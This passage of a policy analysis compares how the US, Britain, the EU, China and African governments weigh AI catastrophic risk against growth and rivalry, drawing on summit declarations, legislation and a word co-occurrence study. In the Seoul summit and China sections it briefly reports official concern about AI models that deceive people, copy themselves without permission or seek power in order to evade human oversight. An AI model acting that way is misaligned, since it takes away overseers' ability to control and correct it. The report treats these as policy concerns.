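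The count is still useful when compared with the votes a law would need. If all 42 senators and no others supported a strict bill, it would be 18 votes short of the 60 it needs. The 120 representatives would be 170 votes short of overriding a veto. A bill on catastrophic risk therefore needs support from many members who have not said they fear a catastrophe, and they will want another reason to vote for it.

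### Power bills, jobs, children and company requests

Anger over data centres is the most serious rival explanation for Washington's interest in AI. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't separate voters who feared extinction from those who resented the noise of cooling fans. The Tom's Hardware article *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash against data centres to power bills, noise and other local effects as well as to AI in general.

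The legislative record supports this. In April, months before Coxon resigned, Representative Greg Landsman proposed that data centres pay the full cost of their energy. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would protect electricity customers from data centre costs and change how the government issues permits. No bill on loss of control had come close to a vote like that. Trump also asked companies, utilities and governors to sign a pledge to protect customers, and told communities to demand payment from data centres.

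Power bills do not explain, however, why members proposed kill switches or tests for loss of control, or why so many spoke up in the week that Coxon resigned. Anger over data centres probably made AI an election issue, and some politicians then used the result to support other aims. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, although the ballot measures had been about data centres. Kingdon's account predicts this, since the election opened a policy window and she used it to promote a proposal.

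Concern about jobs explains less of Washington's response. Representative Bill Foster said his constituents often named AI as their main concern, and workers' welfare is on the Democrats' agenda for 2027. But none of the federal steps in the table required anything of companies that replace workers. Voters may care a lot about jobs, but legislators may find it easier to agree on electricity charges.

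Child safety was a federal concern before the incidents. In March, the White House asked Congress to protect children, stop electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Loss of control was not one of these aims. The request helps explain why both parties accept some AI regulation, but not why they became more interested in catastrophic risk in September.

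Companies also asked for rules. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national requirements and emailed congressional offices to urge action. It also said it would support global standards "if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The White House instead gave the companies a voluntary accord, so, at least in public, they had asked for stricter rules than they received. A sceptic could say that OpenAI expected Trump to refuse, or mainly wanted a federal law to replace state ones. The companies' influence is easier to see in the form of the accord, which lets them do most of the checking, than in the decision to act that month.

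### Laws that both fears support

Some measures appeal both to people who fear losing to China and to people who fear a catastrophe. Wiblin thinks a few could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. Congress could also put them in the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto because it funds the armed forces.

| Measure | For someone who fears strategic loss | For someone who fears catastrophe |
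|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Stops China from copying the best models | Keeps dangerous models from spreading |
| Tighter chip controls | Slow China down | Leave American developers more time for safety, if they use it |
| Compulsory incident reports | Reveal foreign attacks | Reveal failures of control while they are small |
| A kill switch with a government power to use it | Stops a hijacked model, but could take a useful one out of service | Lets people stop a system that escapes control |
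| Sharing test methods with China | Could help a rival | Could make both countries' models safer |
| Slower development | Gives up some of the lead | Gives researchers more time |

The two groups mostly agree on the first three rows and disagree on the last two. The kill switch is in between. Its supporters can present it as a defence against foreign hackers, but a developer may worry that officials will use it too readily.

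Agreement on a measure can also hide disagreement about how strict it should be. Wiblin suggests that Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they have secured their existing ones against theft. This appeals to anyone who wants to keep American technology from China. But AI companies are probably still far from secure enough to keep out a powerful state. If Congress required that level of security, the law might stop training for years.

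People who fear a catastrophe might welcome that delay, but those who fear China would probably accept a lower level, or let training continue while companies improved their security. The two groups could therefore vote together for the principle and then fight over the deadline, which would determine how much the law slowed AI development.

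## How other governments rank the same threats

American officials often say that the race with China leaves them little room to restrain AI companies. Other governments' policies offer only a rough test of this explanation, because countries also differ in wealth, law and whether they have any frontier developers to regulate. If rivalry keeps catastrophic risk a low priority, countries with no hope of winning the race should find it easier to act on it, and China should restrain its own companies as little as the United States does.

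### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023 governments have met at four AI summits and published a declaration after each. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They gave frontier AI special attention and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or failures of control. They also mentioned bias, privacy and growth, but the joint work they planned was on frontier risks.

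At the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, governments treated innovation and inclusivity as equal to safety. Yet the ministers' statement, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), was more specific about catastrophe than the earlier declaration. Ministers named models that could help small groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to draft thresholds for severe risk before the next summit.

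That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and the French hosts called it the AI Action Summit. They used "action" mainly to mean the adoption of AI, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The signatories agreed on a platform for public-interest AI, more work on AI's environmental impact and a network to study its effects on jobs, but not on thresholds for severe risk. Many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but they used the summit to show new products.

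The New Delhi summit of February 2026 went further in the same direction. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is mostly about affordable access, skills and economic growth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". On security, the governments agreed only that it was important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better.

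| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Catastrophic risk | Growth and access | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Central | Secondary | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 27 and the EU for the ministers' text | Specific dangers, with thresholds to follow | Equal to safety | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs | No specific commitments | Central | No | Yes |
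| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Absent | Central | Yes | Yes |

Rivalry between the United States and China doesn't explain this change well. The United States had restricted chip sales to China a year before Bletchley, yet both governments signed a warning about catastrophe there. The race may have felt closer by the Paris summit, which opened three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. But the hosts had changed too, and the new hosts wanted investment. France announced more than €109 billion at its summit, and India expected over $200 billion within two years.

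The meetings also grew, from about 100 participants at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris, who came from over 100 countries. Most of those countries have no frontier developer, so their governments had more reason to ask for access to AI than for limits on it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people hoped the Indian summit would keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

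None of the four declarations was binding, so their wording may have changed more than governments' priorities did. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) quotes two opposing views of the New Delhi text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought having any commitments at all mattered most, because governments could later make them binding. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute saw the wide support, especially from the United States, as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda.

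### Why Washington and London refused to sign in Paris

China signed the Paris AI summit declaration, but its main rival, the United States, did not. The co-hosts, France and India, also failed to persuade the United Kingdom to sign (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, wrote that the American and British governments refused "apparently for contrary reasons".

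The United States gave no official reason for its refusal. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Trump administration was opposing similar policies at home, so the refusal probably had more to do with ideology than with China. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but the declaration did not establish any such governance.

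The British government complained that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. An official quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* denied that Britain was following the United States. But national security also received very little attention in New Delhi, and Britain signed that declaration. Britain made the same choice as the United States at all four summits. Four cases are too few to prove that Britain was following the United States, but they make its stated reason look incomplete.

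### Britain's missing law

Britain has promised a law on frontier AI for more than two years. The Conservative government that hosted the Bletchley summit preferred not to legislate quickly. In a statement to Parliament after the summit, ministers pointed instead to the new AI Safety Institute, a scientific report on frontier AI, and their efforts to get companies to publish safety policies.

Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Once in government, Labour said in the July King's Speech that it would seek to legislate for such rules, and in November Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said the legislation would come in 2025. But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law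 and a single regulator.

Britain has no lead over China, so its ministers can't have been protecting one. They did want American technology companies to invest in the country, and a dispute over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work made any AI bill harder to write. American priorities may also have affected British ones indirectly. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed Britain's refusal to sign in Paris partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

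Spending gives a different picture of British priorities. The body that became the AI Safety Institute started in 2023 with £100 million, more than ten times what Congress allowed for its American counterpart in 2024. Parliament also passed laws on present harms, including duties on online platforms to protect children and a ban on creating sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. British governments have funded research on catastrophic risk but have not required developers to reduce it.

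### What Europe postponed and what it kept

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction among those risks.

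The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery start in August 2028.

The European Commission defended the delay as a way to cut costs and make European companies more competitive. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already said in Paris that Europe wanted a place in the global AI race and that leadership was "up for grabs". She announced a programme meant to bring investment to €200 billion. In this version of the race, Europe's competitors included its American allies, and the danger was economic decline rather than military defeat. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies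 would use to show compliance were not ready.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. The Commission can now demand information from developers, fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

The EU thus delayed protection against a present harm, discrimination, while keeping its powers over catastrophic risk. If governments always put tangible threats first, the EU would have done the reverse. It probably chose this order because the high-risk duties would have imposed costs on thousands of European businesses, whereas most developers of the largest models are American or Chinese. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans using AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These harms are easy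 to picture, and hardly any European company would defend them.

### China's rules on content and control

Chinese leaders usually discuss the dangers of AI together with its benefits, and official texts call for equal emphasis on development and security, a broad term that includes the stability of society and of the Party's rule. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brought the country unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for systems to give early warning of those risks and respond to emergencies.

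| Concern | Official response | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Social and political stability | 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values"; services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment | Yes |
| Deception | Labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 | Yes |
| Harm from humanlike companions | Rules on humanlike AI services since July 2026 | Yes |
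| Loss of control | A 2024 safety framework, revised in 2025, which mentions AI that copies itself and seeks power over people | No |

Concern for development also affected the rules. Regulators softened the published draft of the 2023 measures and exempted models that companies develop but do not offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable system without meeting the duties that apply to a public chatbot.

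Beijing has restrained its companies even while competing with the United States. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable humanlike custom agents before rules on such services took effect in July 2026. An American official could have argued that similar rules in the United States would let China take the market. Chinese officials accepted the equivalent risk for their own companies, presumably because they saw the services as a threat to users or to social order.

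China's approach to loss of control looks more like that of the United States. Chinese officials describe the danger and support research on it, but do not make developers prove that they can control their models. CSIS notes that China announced its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes around the time of the Paris summit, though it works somewhat differently. Chinese leaders may have avoided binding duties because they fear falling behind, because they think the danger is still distant, or both. Their public statements do not make the reason clear.

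### Three meanings of "safety"

Guo and Zhang compared what governments mean by "safety" in laws, executive orders and strategies that the EU, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025. They used software to find terms that occur near each other, recording each pair that appeared within a moving window of 15 terms.

Common words often appear together by chance, so Guo and Zhang scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

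NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means neither appears without the other. Suppose "safety" is in 10 percent of windows, "health" is in 5 percent, and both are in 2.5 percent. By chance, both would be in only 0.5 percent, so they appear together five times as often as expected, and the score is about 0.44.

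Guo and Zhang also measured how central each term was. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms it is linked to. In the EU texts, "high risk" scored 0.367, meaning it was linked to 18 of the other 49 terms. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms. Guo and Zhang treat it as a sign of the procedures or sectors through which a government exercises power.

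| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Education (0.437) | Generated content (0.484) |
| Closest association with "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

On one reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs certification before sale. The United States treats it as a system that engineers should make reliable, with different agencies handling schools, jobs and finance. China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. American and Chinese officials could therefore both sign a commitment to "AI safety" and then work on different problems.

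Guo and Zhang conclude that rivalry alone can't explain why the three fail to coordinate, because they aren't regulating the same thing. This is plausible for rules on hiring software or chatbots, but governments that disagree about what "safety" means can still compete for the same chips. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that counting which words occur together can't show why officials chose a policy or how strictly they enforce it.

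The American results are the weakest. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the US texts, compared with 154 times in the EU texts and 196 times (as *anquan*) in the Chinese ones. "Robustness" appears in just 15 windows, and a single mention would produce that many because each window is 15 terms long. The main evidence that Americans understand safety as engineering performance therefore seems to be one sentence. "Finance" has one of the highest eigenvector scores although it occurs only six times.

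The US texts also include Biden's since-revoked Executive Order 14110. Privacy and discrimination are prominent in the American network, but they were not priorities for the White House in late 2026. In Trump's directives, "safety" would probably appear alongside different terms. The contrast between Europe and China is more reliable because it is based on more mentions and fits the laws both have passed.

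### Catching up without a rival

African governments make a useful comparison because they are not competing to build frontier AI. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied 35 speeches and statements from ten African countries and the African Union, as well as national strategies from thirteen countries and one continental strategy. They read each document and graded how much attention it gave to development and to safety.

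All 14 strategies got the highest grade for development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to become a hub for the continent. Only Nigeria and Morocco got a high grade for safety, and six countries got a low one. Morocco was the only country whose leaders gave development less than top emphasis in their speeches.

Leaders did not always repeat the cautions in their own strategies. Ethiopia's strategy did fairly well on safety, but the country's leaders said little about it in public. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed summed up his view as "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

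African governments mainly discussed present harms, such as disinformation, biased software, breaches of privacy and lost jobs. Altered audio clips had already appeared during Kenya's 2022 election. The governments gave little attention to the possibility that advanced systems would escape human control or concentrate power in a few states and companies.

Poverty explains part of this, since a health ministry without enough clinics has urgent uses for its money. Iluobe and Selvan add that present harms are easier to act on, and that deepfakes often target politicians themselves. But they argue that African governments cannot leave the larger risks until they are richer. Countries are already choosing infrastructure and suppliers that will be hard to replace, and technology companies influence which issues officials treat as priorities.

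Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, so a Zambian safety law would have almost no effect on how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its systems. A government could therefore say it has little power over loss of control, but Iluobe and Selvan think this is a reason to take part in international rule-making. Only one African country belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. Their grades are the judgements of two researchers who want African governments to do more about safety, and the documents may not match what officials do. But the emphasis on development is so consistent that a different reader would probably find it too.

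### Where rivalry makes a difference

The African strategies and Britain's lack of an AI law suggest that governments can neglect catastrophic risk even without a strategic rival. A desire for investment or a fear of falling behind economically can have much the same effect as rivalry. Ending the rivalry between the US and China would therefore not be enough to make every government put safety first.

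Rivalry better explains how governments trade and choose partners. In November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries agreed to protect AI supply chains "amid competition with China", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Nine months earlier, India had made wider access to AI the theme of its own summit. The two policies are compatible, since a country that wants more AI needs reliable supplies of chips and minerals, but India chose to secure them by siding with the United States in its rivalry with China.

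Rivalry may also help explain why, by early December, neither the United States nor China had passed a law limiting how developers train frontier models. It does not explain why China accepted costly rules on chatbots, or why the EU kept its powers over the largest models despite its worries about competitiveness. China's rules protect social order and the Party's authority, which its leaders value at least as much as speed. In Europe, the cost of the rules falls mainly on foreign companies. This suggests that governments act on catastrophic risk more readily when another country's industry bears the cost, which is bad for safety in the two countries that build most frontier AI.
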